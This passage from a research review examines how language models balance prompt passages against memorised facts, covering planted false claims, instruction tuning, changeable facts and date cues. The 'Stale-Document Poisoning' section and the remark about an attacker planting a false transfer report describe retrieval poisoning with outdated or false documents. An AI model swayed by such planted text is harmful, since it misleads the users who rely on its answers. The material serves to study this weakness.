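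A model may also be less likely to follow a document that contradicts its own earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 450 PopQA questions with the false document alone, then repeated the test with the model's closed-book answer as an earlier turn in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99% of the time without the earlier turn and 85% with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 98% to 84%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Writing "You said" and the answer in the same message as the document had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. However, the version with separate turns also included the words "New source disagrees," so the drop could come from that warning instead of the model's earlier answer.

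### Text that merely has to be present

A passage can interfere with memory without contradicting it. Cheng and colleagues selected questions that each of six models had answered correctly without help, then added between one and four irrelevant documents. They told the models to combine the documents with their own knowledge and included "unknown" as an answer option. On questions drawn from PopQA, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time and Qwen2 7B 81%. OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, chose it only 6% of the time. Asking the models to write out their knowledge first cut the rate below 5% for all six, so they had been failing to use knowledge they still had.

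Relevant text could have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues asked about invented organisms, giving the model a passage with half of what it needed; it had to recall the rest. GPT-4o chose "unknown" in 60% of cases with the passage and 36% without it. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 63% and 24%. The researchers read 200 cases in which Llama had answered correctly without the passage but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the passage and the answer options, often adding that there was too little information. o1 again differed, choosing "unknown" less often when it had the passage.

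Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated prose between a false claim and the question lowered the rate of planted answers in some models and raised it in others. The largest drop, 39 percentage points, was in a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters. The order also mattered. When the prose came first and the false claim came right before the question, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters chose the planted answer 41% of the time instead of 93%.

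Merely naming a city can sway a small model. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model they tested behaved much as if the word "not" were absent. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, chose the planted city 42 percentage points less often. Repetition strongly affected models of every size. When the false statement appeared twice instead of once, all the Pythia models chose the planted city between 85% and 97% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage helped models in the passage task but did not distract them much in the memory task.

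### How well the model knows the fact

A model should hold more firmly to a fact that appears often in its training data. Researchers usually can't count those appearances, so they use a substitute such as views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For facts that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B knew, Cheng and colleagues found memorization ratios of nearly 80% on the most popular subjects, almost twice those on the least popular.

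Jeripity Venkata divided the 450 PopQA questions into three groups by page views. The table shows how often models switched to the false answer after first giving their own.

| Model | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |

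These differences may overstate how much popularity protects a correctly memorized fact. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, and the analysis also included the questions they got wrong. Some of the pattern could reflect obscure questions for which the model's answer from memory was only a wrong guess. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the questions a model could not answer.

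Fouilhé and colleagues used word frequency to estimate how often countries appear in training data, and asked models for the countries' capitals. 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to answer from memory instead of the prompt when the country's name was common in written English. Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such relationship. Its training data may have mentioned even the rarer names often enough for it to learn those capitals firmly, or general word frequency may be a poor guide to what that data contains.

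The language of the question also affects what a model can recall. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, translated two question sets into ten languages. GPT-4o-mini answered 53% of the factual questions correctly in English and 26% in Bengali. When the question and a false passage were in the same language, the six models kept their correct factual answers 13% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in Afrikaans to 16% in Chinese. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, the average was 28%, so the rate differed much more between kinds of question than between languages. Having only two possible answers may account for part of that gap, because an unsure model will more often repeat its original answer by chance.

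Zhao and colleagues also varied the language of the passage. They conclude that passages in languages with plenty of training data are the most persuasive on reasoning questions, while on factual questions it matters more that the two languages are related. The first conclusion is uncertain because they treat Bengali as lower-resource in one analysis and high-resource in another.

### A proposal to sort conflicts into three regimes

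Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of conflict seem to disagree because they have tested three different situations:

- If the prompt contains only a document, the document's quality matters most.
- If the model's own answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just given it, the strength of its memory matters most.
- If the task specifies a source, the task matters most.

The instruction experiment supports the last of these, since changing the instruction moved every model by at least 29 points. But Sun and colleagues found that the passage still changed the answers of models told to ignore it, and more so when it was plausible.

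The distinction between the first two situations is less well supported. On this account, memory strength should matter little when a document appears alone. That was true of four of the five models, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 95% of the time on obscure subjects and 72% on popular ones. Other experiments with a single document or statement also found that memory strength mattered. It affected most of the models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues, and models in ClashEval followed the prompt less often when they were more confident.

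Jeripity Venkata did not run a new experiment to test the claim about document quality, and used the same kind of bare sentence throughout. The claim relies on comparing Longpre and colleagues with Xie and colleagues, whose designs differ in several ways at once. Jeripity Venkata also states that context suppresses known answers in over 60% of cases across three kinds of knowledge, but the source cited for this, Cheng and colleagues, reports that figure only for scientific knowledge. The three regimes are a useful checklist for comparing experiments, but we can't yet use them to predict which source a model will answer from.

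### What training changes

Instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, trains a model on example requests and good replies. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that models' reliance on context rose at first and then fell as the tuning went on, even though many of the requests used in instruction tuning include a text to work from. This happened with three instruction datasets and in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models.

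Although its description of particular models is now mainly of historical interest, *Context-Parametric Inversion* showed that more instruction tuning does not necessarily make a model follow its prompt. The paper attributes this to training examples whose passage agrees with what the model already knows. A model can get such an example right without reading the passage, so training on it can strengthen recall instead of reading. The paper's proposed remedies brought only limited gains.

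Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related loss. After tuning, models became worse at extracting information from text the user supplied, but only when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. They link the decline to models learning a bias between the two roles during tuning. Few requests in the three datasets they examined depended on earlier text, so training did little to reward attention to the user's words. When they marked the context-dependent requests during training, performance on such tasks improved.

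Later work changed the training examples. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given and less on parametric memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a stronger version of this training, in which the passages contradict the model's memory, so the model can answer correctly only by using the passage.

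Training a model to accept only correct claims from the prompt is harder than training it to accept claims in general. Li and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of correct, false and conflicting claims. Afterwards, Qwen3 8B kept its correct answer when given a false claim 67% of the time, up from 18%, but it accepted a correct claim over its own wrong answer only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Llama 3 8B also became better at resisting false claims and worse at accepting correct ones.

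Because the examples matter so much, post-training has no single effect. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the rate of answers from memory fell by 13 points on average in Qwen3, rose by 21 in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3, and fell by 5 in the Ministral versions trained for reasoning. Their tests left out the chat template, so they could have missed the kind of loss that Wang and colleagues found.

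Pre-training also affects the balance. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) trained small models to label items from 12,800 classes and varied how unevenly the classes appeared. The frequency of each class followed this rule:

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

Here x is the class's rank by frequency, with 1 for the most common, and α sets how uneven the frequencies are. When α was 0, every class was equally rare, and the models learned to use the labels in their prompts but memorised none. When α was high, they memorised the common classes and lost the ability to learn from the prompt. At α = 1 they memorised common classes and could still learn from the prompt. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) similarly found that uneven data make a model more likely to rely on memory for common items and on the prompt for rare ones.

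These small models were learning labels rather than resolving conflicts about facts. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to studying such conflicts, using artificial collections of text. Models balanced the two sources only when the training data combined three features that developers might want to remove: repetition within documents, a moderate number of inconsistencies within them, and some facts that were much more common than others. One plausible reason is that repetition trains a model to use earlier text, inconsistencies make that text an unreliable source of answers, and common facts appear often enough for the model to memorize them reliably.

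### Which effects recur across studies

The effect of instructions has the broadest support. All four studies that varied the instruction about which source to use found that it shifted the model's answers, by anywhere from a few points to more than 90. Familiarity also had an effect across tests that measured it by page views, word frequency and, in the susceptibility scores of Du and colleagues, real versus invented names, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 32B were exceptions. Many studies found that training examples can shift the balance, but the direction depends on the examples.

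The evidence on irrelevant text is less settled. Cheng and colleagues showed that it can make models withhold answers they know, which is different from choosing a planted answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it can make models either more likely or less likely to choose a planted answer. Their finding that rewording a question can swing a model's answers also comes from a single study, though the study covered 31 models and most of the modern ones showed large swings.

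Four findings each rest mainly on one paper: the preference for documents over users, the effect of a model's own earlier answer, the differences between languages, and the three-part recipe for pre-training data. The preference for documents is the weakest of these, because it nearly disappeared when the claims were written naturally. The better-supported findings are less independent than they look, because Cheng, Jeripity Venkata and Zhao all drew factual questions from PopQA, which consists largely of stable facts such as who directed a film. None of these experiments shows whether familiarity also makes a model more likely to answer from memory when the fact has changed.

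## Tests with facts that have really changed

Most of the experiments so far set a false passage against a correct memory, so they show little about how a model handles news, where the passage is correct and the memory is out of date. A model that always ignored the passage would keep all its correct answers in a test made of planted falsehoods, but it could not learn that Juan Soto had changed teams.

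Planted answers also tend to contradict facts that cannot change, such as who directed a film, while news usually concerns facts that can change. Wallat and colleagues tested whether models use this distinction.

### Building a test from recent changes

Their test set, WikiRecentChanges, comes from a December 2025 copy of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value. For the changed facts, they kept entries with a start date or event date in 2025, which produced 2,380 facts (an appendix gives 2,350). Comparing two copies of the database from different times would not have isolated real changes, because editors also add and correct old facts. They then sampled a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces and parents.

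The sorting is imperfect. Nearly a fifth of the changed facts are awards, and a new award does not make an earlier one false. More than a quarter of the "stable" facts concern a person's citizenship, political party or religion, all of which can change.

An earlier test set, *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), used a looser definition of stability. It compared versions of Wikidata from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and counted a fact as stable if it was the same in all three. A footballer's club therefore counted as a stable fact if the player happened not to move. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a Wikipedia sentence containing the current answer, it answered 86.9% of simple questions about stable facts correctly and 75.2% of those about changed facts. Counting outdated answers as correct would raise the second figure to 83.5%, so outdated answers account for most of the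 gap. When the model was given 15 passages found by a search, it gave the current answer for only 49.0% of changed facts and an outdated one for roughly another 24%. Some of the outdated answers may have come from the passages, since a player's Wikipedia page usually lists former clubs.

For each fact in WikiRecentChanges, Qwen3 14B invented a false answer of the same type, such as another team in the same league, and wrote a short passage supporting it. It also wrote a true passage by paraphrasing the relevant Wikipedia page. Because the same model wrote both in the same encyclopedic style, fluency gives little clue to which is true. Combining two kinds of fact with two kinds of passage gives four conditions:

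| Question | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fact: where was Soto born? | Santo Domingo (agrees with memory) | Havana (should be rejected) |
| Changed fact: which team does Soto play for? | The Mets (should be accepted) | The White Sox (false, but the fact can change) |

Wallat and colleagues call the Havana and Mets conditions diagnostic. In both, the passage contradicts the model's memory, and whether the fact can change determines which one to use. A model that always answers from the passage gets the team right and the birthplace wrong, while one that always answers from memory does the opposite. To do well on both, a model has to treat the two kinds of fact differently.

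### Models accept true updates and false passages alike

All eight models in the study were open, and six write a reasoning trace before answering. The prompt included instructions to evaluate the passage critically and not to use it just because it was there.

No model did well in both diagnostic conditions. Qwen3 8B answered 80.5% of questions about changed facts correctly when given a true passage, but it also adopted the false answer for 87.2% of stable facts. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models in the study, adopted fewer false answers (57.8%) but also answered fewer questions about changed facts correctly (63.7%).

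Some of those false answers were to questions the model could not answer from memory. Closed-book, gpt-oss-120b gave the correct answer for 57.0% of the stable facts. It adopted the false answer for 43.0% of the facts it had answered correctly and 77.4of the rest. Wallat and colleagues conclude that whether a model can answer correctly from memory has little effect on whether it accepts a passage. That is roughly true of the weaker models, but for gpt-oss-120b the difference is 34 percentage points. Even so, a model that rejected false passages because birthplaces don't change should adopt the false answer for far fewer than 43.0% of the facts it can recall.

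When models failed to give the updated answer, they often did not give the answer they remembered either. The smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the correct answer for 51.5% of changed facts and repeated its closed-book answer for 10.1%. At least 31% of its replies matched neither of these answers nor the planted false one.

### Noticing a conflict, recognising change and acting on it

Wallat and colleagues divided the reasoning into three steps to find where it breaks down. The model must notice that the passage contradicts its memory, recognise whether the fact can change, and use that to decide whether to accept the passage. They had Qwen3 14B check for each step in 1,000 reasoning traces from each diagnostic condition. For half of the traces about stable facts, they chose questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book.

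| Step found in the trace | Qwen3 8B: stable fact, false passage | Qwen3 8B: changed fact, true passage | gpt-oss-120b: stable fact, false passage | gpt-oss-120b: changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the conflict | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Recognised whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Used this to accept or reject the passage | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

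Qwen3 8B usually failed at the first step. It knew half of the stable answers but noticed a conflict in only 16.8% of traces. The larger model noticed more conflicts and usually discussed whether the fact could change. With stable facts, however, it recognised that the fact was stable or changeable in 79.0% of traces but used this to decide in only 3.5%.

The results for changed facts are harder to interpret. Wallat and colleagues describe conflict detection as largely solved in the larger model, yet the model detected a conflict in only 19.6% of these traces. It also used changeability to decide in 62.9%, which would be impossible if it had to detect a conflict first. One likely reason is that the judge's definition of using changeability included reasoning about the knowledge cutoff, which doesn't require a conflict. The traces also probably come from a prompt that explicitly asked about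 change. This kind of reasoning appeared in 60.6% of gpt-oss-120b's traces for this condition with such a prompt, and in 20.0% with the standard prompt.

Without that encouragement, the six reasoning models used changeability in at most 1.3% of traces about stable facts and 3% to 36% of traces about changed facts. The rates were almost the same for true and false passages. The models therefore treat stable and changed facts differently in their written reasoning. But a trace is not a reliable record of what produced the answer, so it's important to check whether more reasoning about change leads to better answers.

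### Adding today's date and the knowledge cutoff

Wallat and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first was "Today is {date}. Your knowledge cutoff is {cutoff}.", with the real values filled in. The second added a hint to those dates, asking the model to put special emphasis on whether the answer would change over time. Each table cell gives the rate with the standard prompt, then with the dates, then with the dates and the hint.

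| Model | Changed fact, true passage: correct | Stable fact, false passage: adopted | Changed fact, false passage: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 → 72.7 → 72.9% | 76.4 → 79.5 → 81.4% | 75.2 → 80.1 → 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 83.2 → 82.2 → 79.5% | 94.0 → 93.3 → 91.9% | 88.9 → 86.6 → 83.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5 → 81.8 → 78.5% | 91.3 → 90.7 → 90.5% | 86.1 → 87.1 → 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5 → 86.4 → 87.1% | 87.2 → 85.0 → 86.2% | 86.2 → 92.3 → 92.7% |
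| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5 → 63.8 → 71.6% | 58.6 → 59.1 → 62.7% | 44.7 → 54.0 → 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.7 → 70.6 → 74.5% | 57.8 → 57.0 → 57.5% | 60.6 → 65.5 → 74.1% |

The dates alone raised accuracy on changed facts by 3 to 12 points in five of the six models. They barely changed how often models adopted false answers about stable facts. Adding the hint helped the two gpt-oss models further, had little effect on Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 8B, and lowered accuracy in the other two.

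These results don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that prompting models to consider mutability "does not improve factual accuracy". That is a fair summary for stable facts, but on changed facts gpt-oss-20b gained 20 points from the dates and hint together, 8 of them from the hint. The body of the paper mentions this gain but calls the increases slight. The introduction says that accuracy did not improve consistently, which is closer to the data.

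However, the models that gained did not become better at telling true passages from false ones. With the dates and hint, gpt-oss-20b also adopted 68.9% of the false answers about changed facts, up from 44.7%, so it had become more willing to accept any passage about such facts. That is defensible when the model has no other evidence, but it would help an attacker who planted a false report of a transfer.

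The increase could mean that the model used the dates to infer that its memory of changeable facts was out of date. But the dates may also have made the passages more believable. The passages about changed facts often mention 2025, and a model whose training data end in June 2024 can mistake such passages for fiction or prediction. In one trace, about the footballer Adriano Grimaldi, gpt-oss-20b first reasoned that a passage beginning "As of 2025" might be hypothetical because 2025 was past its cutoff. It then took account of the date in the prompt, 10 December 2025, and accepted the passage as relevant. A date line that works this way would help even if the model did not consider whether the fact could change.

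How often a model reasons about change is a poor guide to its accuracy. On changed facts with true passages, adding the dates cut the share of OLMo 3 7B's traces containing such reasoning from 34.7% to 15.0%, while accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.8%.

### Shifting the years and dating the passage

If models reason about change because they expect their memory to be out of date, they should do so more often when more time has passed. Wallat and colleagues tested this on 1,000 changed facts by moving the stated current date and the years in the passages forward. Qwen3 8B reasoned about change slightly less often after a one-year shift but more often after five or ten years. Because both dates moved together, the result does not show which one mattered.

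They also tried stating the document date, in sentences such as "The retrieved context is from 2023". For changed facts with true passages, gpt-oss-120b used changeability in 28.1% of traces when the prompt gave no document date, 35.6% when it gave 2023 and 20.2% when it gave 2025. The figures for Qwen3 8B were 20.5%, 27.0% and 11.1%. For stable facts, neither model used changeability in more than 1.5% of traces.

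Wallat and colleagues suggest that the 2023 label led models to reason about whether the passage was older than their own knowledge. But a passage about a 2025 event cannot date from 2023, and that contradiction could have prompted the extra reasoning. These tests measured only what models wrote in their traces, so they don't show whether a model would rely less on an outdated document. Testing that requires experiments that change only the date.

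### Are changeable facts easier or harder to override?

Two papers from 2024 had already reached opposite conclusions about whether models give up changeable facts more readily than stable ones. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that models do. They classified facts by relation, so every fact about a person's sports team counted as mutable and every fact about a birthplace as immutable. For each model, they selected facts it had answered perfectly and with high confidence, then replaced each answer with a random one of the same type. The prompt took the form "Imagine that Soto plays for the White Sox. Then Soto plays for", and an update succeeded if the model completed it with the new answer.

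In five of six models with 7 billion parameters, all but the original LLaMA, updates succeeded more often for mutable facts than for immutable facts with a single answer. For Llama 2 Chat, the rates were 52.6% and 39.7%. The difference did not seem to come from how well known the subjects were, because it generally remained among those with the most Wikipedia pages. However, "imagine that" asks the model to continue from a supposition rather than judge whether a claim is true, so success is weaker evidence than accepting a news report would be.

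Fierro and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifier could usually tell mutable facts from immutable ones, even for relations it had not seen in training. This suggests that the models represent the difference in some form, though they may not use it when answering.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that changeable facts were harder to override. They started from the questions in PopQA and estimated how changeable each fact was from the number of edits to its Wikidata entry, counting facts with more than one edit as temporal and those with none as static. The models were given passages from Wikipedia, either unaltered or with the answer replaced by a similar name. A model counted as persuaded when it gave the passage's answer only after reading the passage. Llama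 2 Chat was persuaded in 78.4% of cases for static facts and 61.0% for temporal facts. The other two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, showed gaps of similar size.

Their main measure, the *coherent persuasion score*, adapts the persuasion score of Du and colleagues to whole answers. The model answers a question ten times without the passage and ten times with it, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. The score is the average difference between the groups from the two sets:

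CP(c) = [1 / (R × U)] × Σ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ), summed over all pairs of groups r and u

Here c is the passage, R is the number of groups without it, and U is the number of groups with it. The term pᵣ is the average probability distribution over words for the answers in group r, and pᵤ is the same for group u. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Because the score compares every pair of groups, varied answers can raise it even if the passage has no effect. For Llama 2 Chat, the score was 6.87 on static facts and 6.59 on temporal ones, a much smaller gap than the one in the share of persuaded cases.

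The number of edits predicted persuasion better than popularity did, but a statistical model using both explained only 14% of the variation. Augenstein, a co-author of DYNAMICQA, still presents the paper's result as evidence that retrieval is least effective for facts that change regularly.

### What the reproduction found

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and confirmed both results under the original conditions. The researchers then applied each study's measures to the other's facts, which required turning questions into sentences to complete and sentences to complete into questions. They also had Llama 3.3 70B write realistic passages for the MuLan facts. The table shows their results for Llama 2 Chat, the model common to all four combinations of measures and facts. The stable facts from MuLan are those with a single answer.

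| Source of the facts | Measure | Stable facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | Successful updates (MuLan's measure) | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MuLan | Persuaded cases (DYNAMICQA's measure) | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| DYNAMICQA | Successful updates (MuLan's measure) | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| DYNAMICQA | Persuaded cases (DYNAMICQA's measure) | 72.5% | 57.7% |

For this model, the direction of the difference depends on which facts are tested, not on which measure is used. Other models mostly followed the same pattern. With DYNAMICQA's measures, all three models tested were easier to persuade about MuLan's mutable facts. With MuLan's measure on DYNAMICQA's facts, three of four models were harder to update on temporal facts, and the fourth showed almost no difference.

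The way DYNAMICQA labels its facts is a likely cause. It uses the same relations for static and temporal facts, including some whose answers can't change, such as who directed a film. An edit to such an entry may correct an error or give the same name in a different form. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts have an edit count of only two. DYNAMICQA may therefore test models on facts with untidy database entries more than on facts that change.

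The two sets also differ in what the models knew. MuLan's update test used only facts the models remembered confidently. On DYNAMICQA, Llama 2 Chat answered 23.0% of static questions and 17.7% of temporal ones correctly without a passage. Those figures come from Dey and colleagues, who corrected the original scoring code, which had mistakenly compared these answers with the substitute names as well. So for most DYNAMICQA questions, the model had no correct memory for the passage to contradict.

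MuLan has the more convincing definition of a changeable fact, but its main result may not hold for other models. Dey and colleagues ran its update test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In the 4-billion-parameter model, updates succeeded 47.4% of the time for mutable facts and 37.7% for immutable ones. In the 1-billion and 12-billion versions, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether context reliably resolves conflicts over facts that change.

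WikiRecentChanges tests more recent models with false passages about both changed and stable facts. Under the standard prompt, six of the eight models adopted false answers slightly less often for changed facts than for stable ones. With the dates and hint, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b instead adopted them more often for changed facts. This difference became much larger in gpt-oss-120b, which adopted 74.1% of false answers about changed facts and 57.5% of those about stable ones. Some models can therefore be more receptive to passages about changeable facts, depending on the prompt.

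### Deciding whether to look for a change

In all these tests, the model receives the new information. A model with web search must first decide whether to look for it, and here too it could consider how likely the fact is to change. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight such models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

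They asked about each event in two ways. One was a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The other was an indirect request, such as one for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book, without naming Hoare. They kept an indirect request only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search turned off. If the model left the person out when search was on, it had probably found the change.

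At high reasoning effort, models nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. When models used their developers' own search tools, median accuracy on the indirect requests was lower than on the direct questions by 27.5 points for deaths and 15.0 points for departures from office. Search records from a separate setup, in which every model used the same search tool, help explain the difference. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, the model ran no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of the failures on deaths. Models checked more often whether someone still held an office. The system prompt in this setup stated the date and the model's knowledge cutoff and told the model to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive.

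Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check offices more readily because officeholders change routinely. The wording of the requests could also contribute. Requests about officeholders called for someone with current authority, such as a mayor who could sign a pledge on behalf of a city, which hints at the need to check who is in office. If models rely on how often a fact changes, they can miss rare changes that matter. Any one person is unlikely to die in a given month, but a death rules out every recommendation that depends on the person being alive.

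## Experiments that change only the date

When a date in the prompt seems to change a model's answer, something else in the prompt may have changed too. Wallat and colleagues, for example, changed the stated current date and the years in their passages together. Other researchers have changed only the date of the question, the date on a document, or a date irrelevant to the question.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

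*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger) collects 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, the standard advice was once to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pumped well. Each document restates a recommendation from a dated official source.

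Their first measure is the share of correct closed-book answers that an outdated document overturns:

P = (1 / |E|) × Σ 1[answer with the outdated document ≠ timely answer], summed over all questions in E

Here E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly closed-book, and |E| is the size of that set. The term in brackets is 1 if the model no longer gives the timely answer and 0 if it still does. A model that knows 80 answers and stops giving 24 of them has a rate of 30%. Unclear replies count as overturned. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

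The most neutral prompt put the old recommendation under a plain header giving the document's year. This overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In another version, which added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the rates rose to 75% and 66%.

The instruction accounts for about half of the overturned answers at these higher rates. It overturned 19 more answers in each model and restored none, bringing the totals to 38 of 51 for Qwen and 35 of 53 for Llama. Those extra 19 are weak evidence of poor judgement, because the models were following the prompt. The rates under the neutral prompt are better evidence that an old document can displace correct knowledge, although placing a document before a question also implies that the model should use it.

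When Ahmed and colleagues compared the four fields, their strongest prompt combined the instruction to trust the outdated document with a header that falsely called it the "most current" one.

| Field | Qwen2.5 7B: neutral | Qwen2.5 7B: strongest prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: neutral | Llama 3.1 8B: strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
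| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Each figure is based on 37 to 60 questions. The neutral medical rate for Qwen differs slightly from the one above because this comparison uses one fewer question. Larger models were no better at keeping their correct answers to medical questions. With the strongest prompt, the document overturned 85% of these answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 91% in Llama 3.1 70B.

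GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly closed-book, between 92% and 100% depending on the field. One outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received. If it was the strongest one, much of the medical figure could again reflect the model following its instructions.

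The model is given the year of the document, but none of the prompt wordings states the current date, so the model can reject the document only by recalling newer guidance. Some models may have received a date anyway, because software often adds one to the prompt without showing it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. If Ahmed and colleagues used that template unchanged, Llama received that outdated date as the current one.

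When given the current recommendation with the strongest prompt, six Qwen and Llama models kept all their correct medical answers and corrected at least 97% of their errors. The models therefore used documents readily whether or not the guidance was still in force. But the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so this comparison can't show how the dates affected the answers.

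### The same document before and after it expires

To isolate the date, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave each model the same document and question with two *evaluation dates*, one before the change and one after. The evaluation date serves as the stated current date. The model had to judge whether the document still applied and choose between the old answer and the new one.

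A legal reversal that they mention in their introduction can illustrate the design. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, US courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose the document summarises *Chevron* and the question is whether a court must defer to the agency:

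| Evaluation date | Correct answer | Extra line in the explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | Yes | "This rule applied until 28 June 2024" |
| 1 March 2025 | No | "This rule applied until 28 June 2024" |

The date-only version leaves out the extra line. Ahmed and colleagues tested two explicit versions, one that stated when validity ends in prose and one that stated it in a small table.

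Their second measure, the *applicability gap*, compares how often the model gives the old answer at the two dates:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R(valid) is the share of items on which the model gives the old answer while the document is still valid, and R(superseded) is the share after it has expired. If a model gives the old answer on 40 of 50 items at the earlier date and 34 at the later one, the gap between them is 80% − 68%, or 12 points. A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points, and one that ignored the date would have a gap of zero.

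| Model | Dates only | End of validity in prose | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly from the old answer to the new one on 6 and 7 of the 50 items. Telling the models in the prompt when the guidance had stopped applying raised this to between 47 and 50.

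This contrast is large, but the two versions differ in what the model has to do. With the extra line, it only has to compare two dates, while without it, the model must also recall that the guidance changed and roughly when. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, before *Loper Bright*. Every model answered all 50 items, whether or not it could recall the new guidance. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right closed-book answer for 74% of recent medical reversals, so it probably also lacked some of the knowledge needed here.

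Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models "do not reliably infer the same rule from ordinary date metadata", but nobody could infer the date of *Loper Bright* from the dates of the document and the question. The test shows that large models can apply an expiry date when given one but seldom supply one themselves. It does not measure how often they knew about the change and failed to use that knowledge.

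The gap can also be near zero because a model gives the old answer at both dates, relying on the document, or the new answer at both, relying on its memory despite the request to answer as of an earlier date. For the small models, comparing dates seems to be difficult in itself, since they often failed even when given the expiry date.

Ahmed and colleagues also asked the small models directly whether dated medical recommendations were current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B called 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded. Recognizing that a recommendation might be outdated did little to stop the models from repeating it. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, Llama gave the superseded answer to 32 of 53 questions it had answered correctly closed-book. Some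 information about dates does affect the answer, however, since changing the model's internal representation of the evaluation date changed which answer it preferred.

### When the newer document is in the prompt too

If missing knowledge explains much of the weak effect of changing only the date, a date should matter more when the prompt also contains the replacement document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested something close to this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards and practices. It used models as judges, which check an answer written by someone else.

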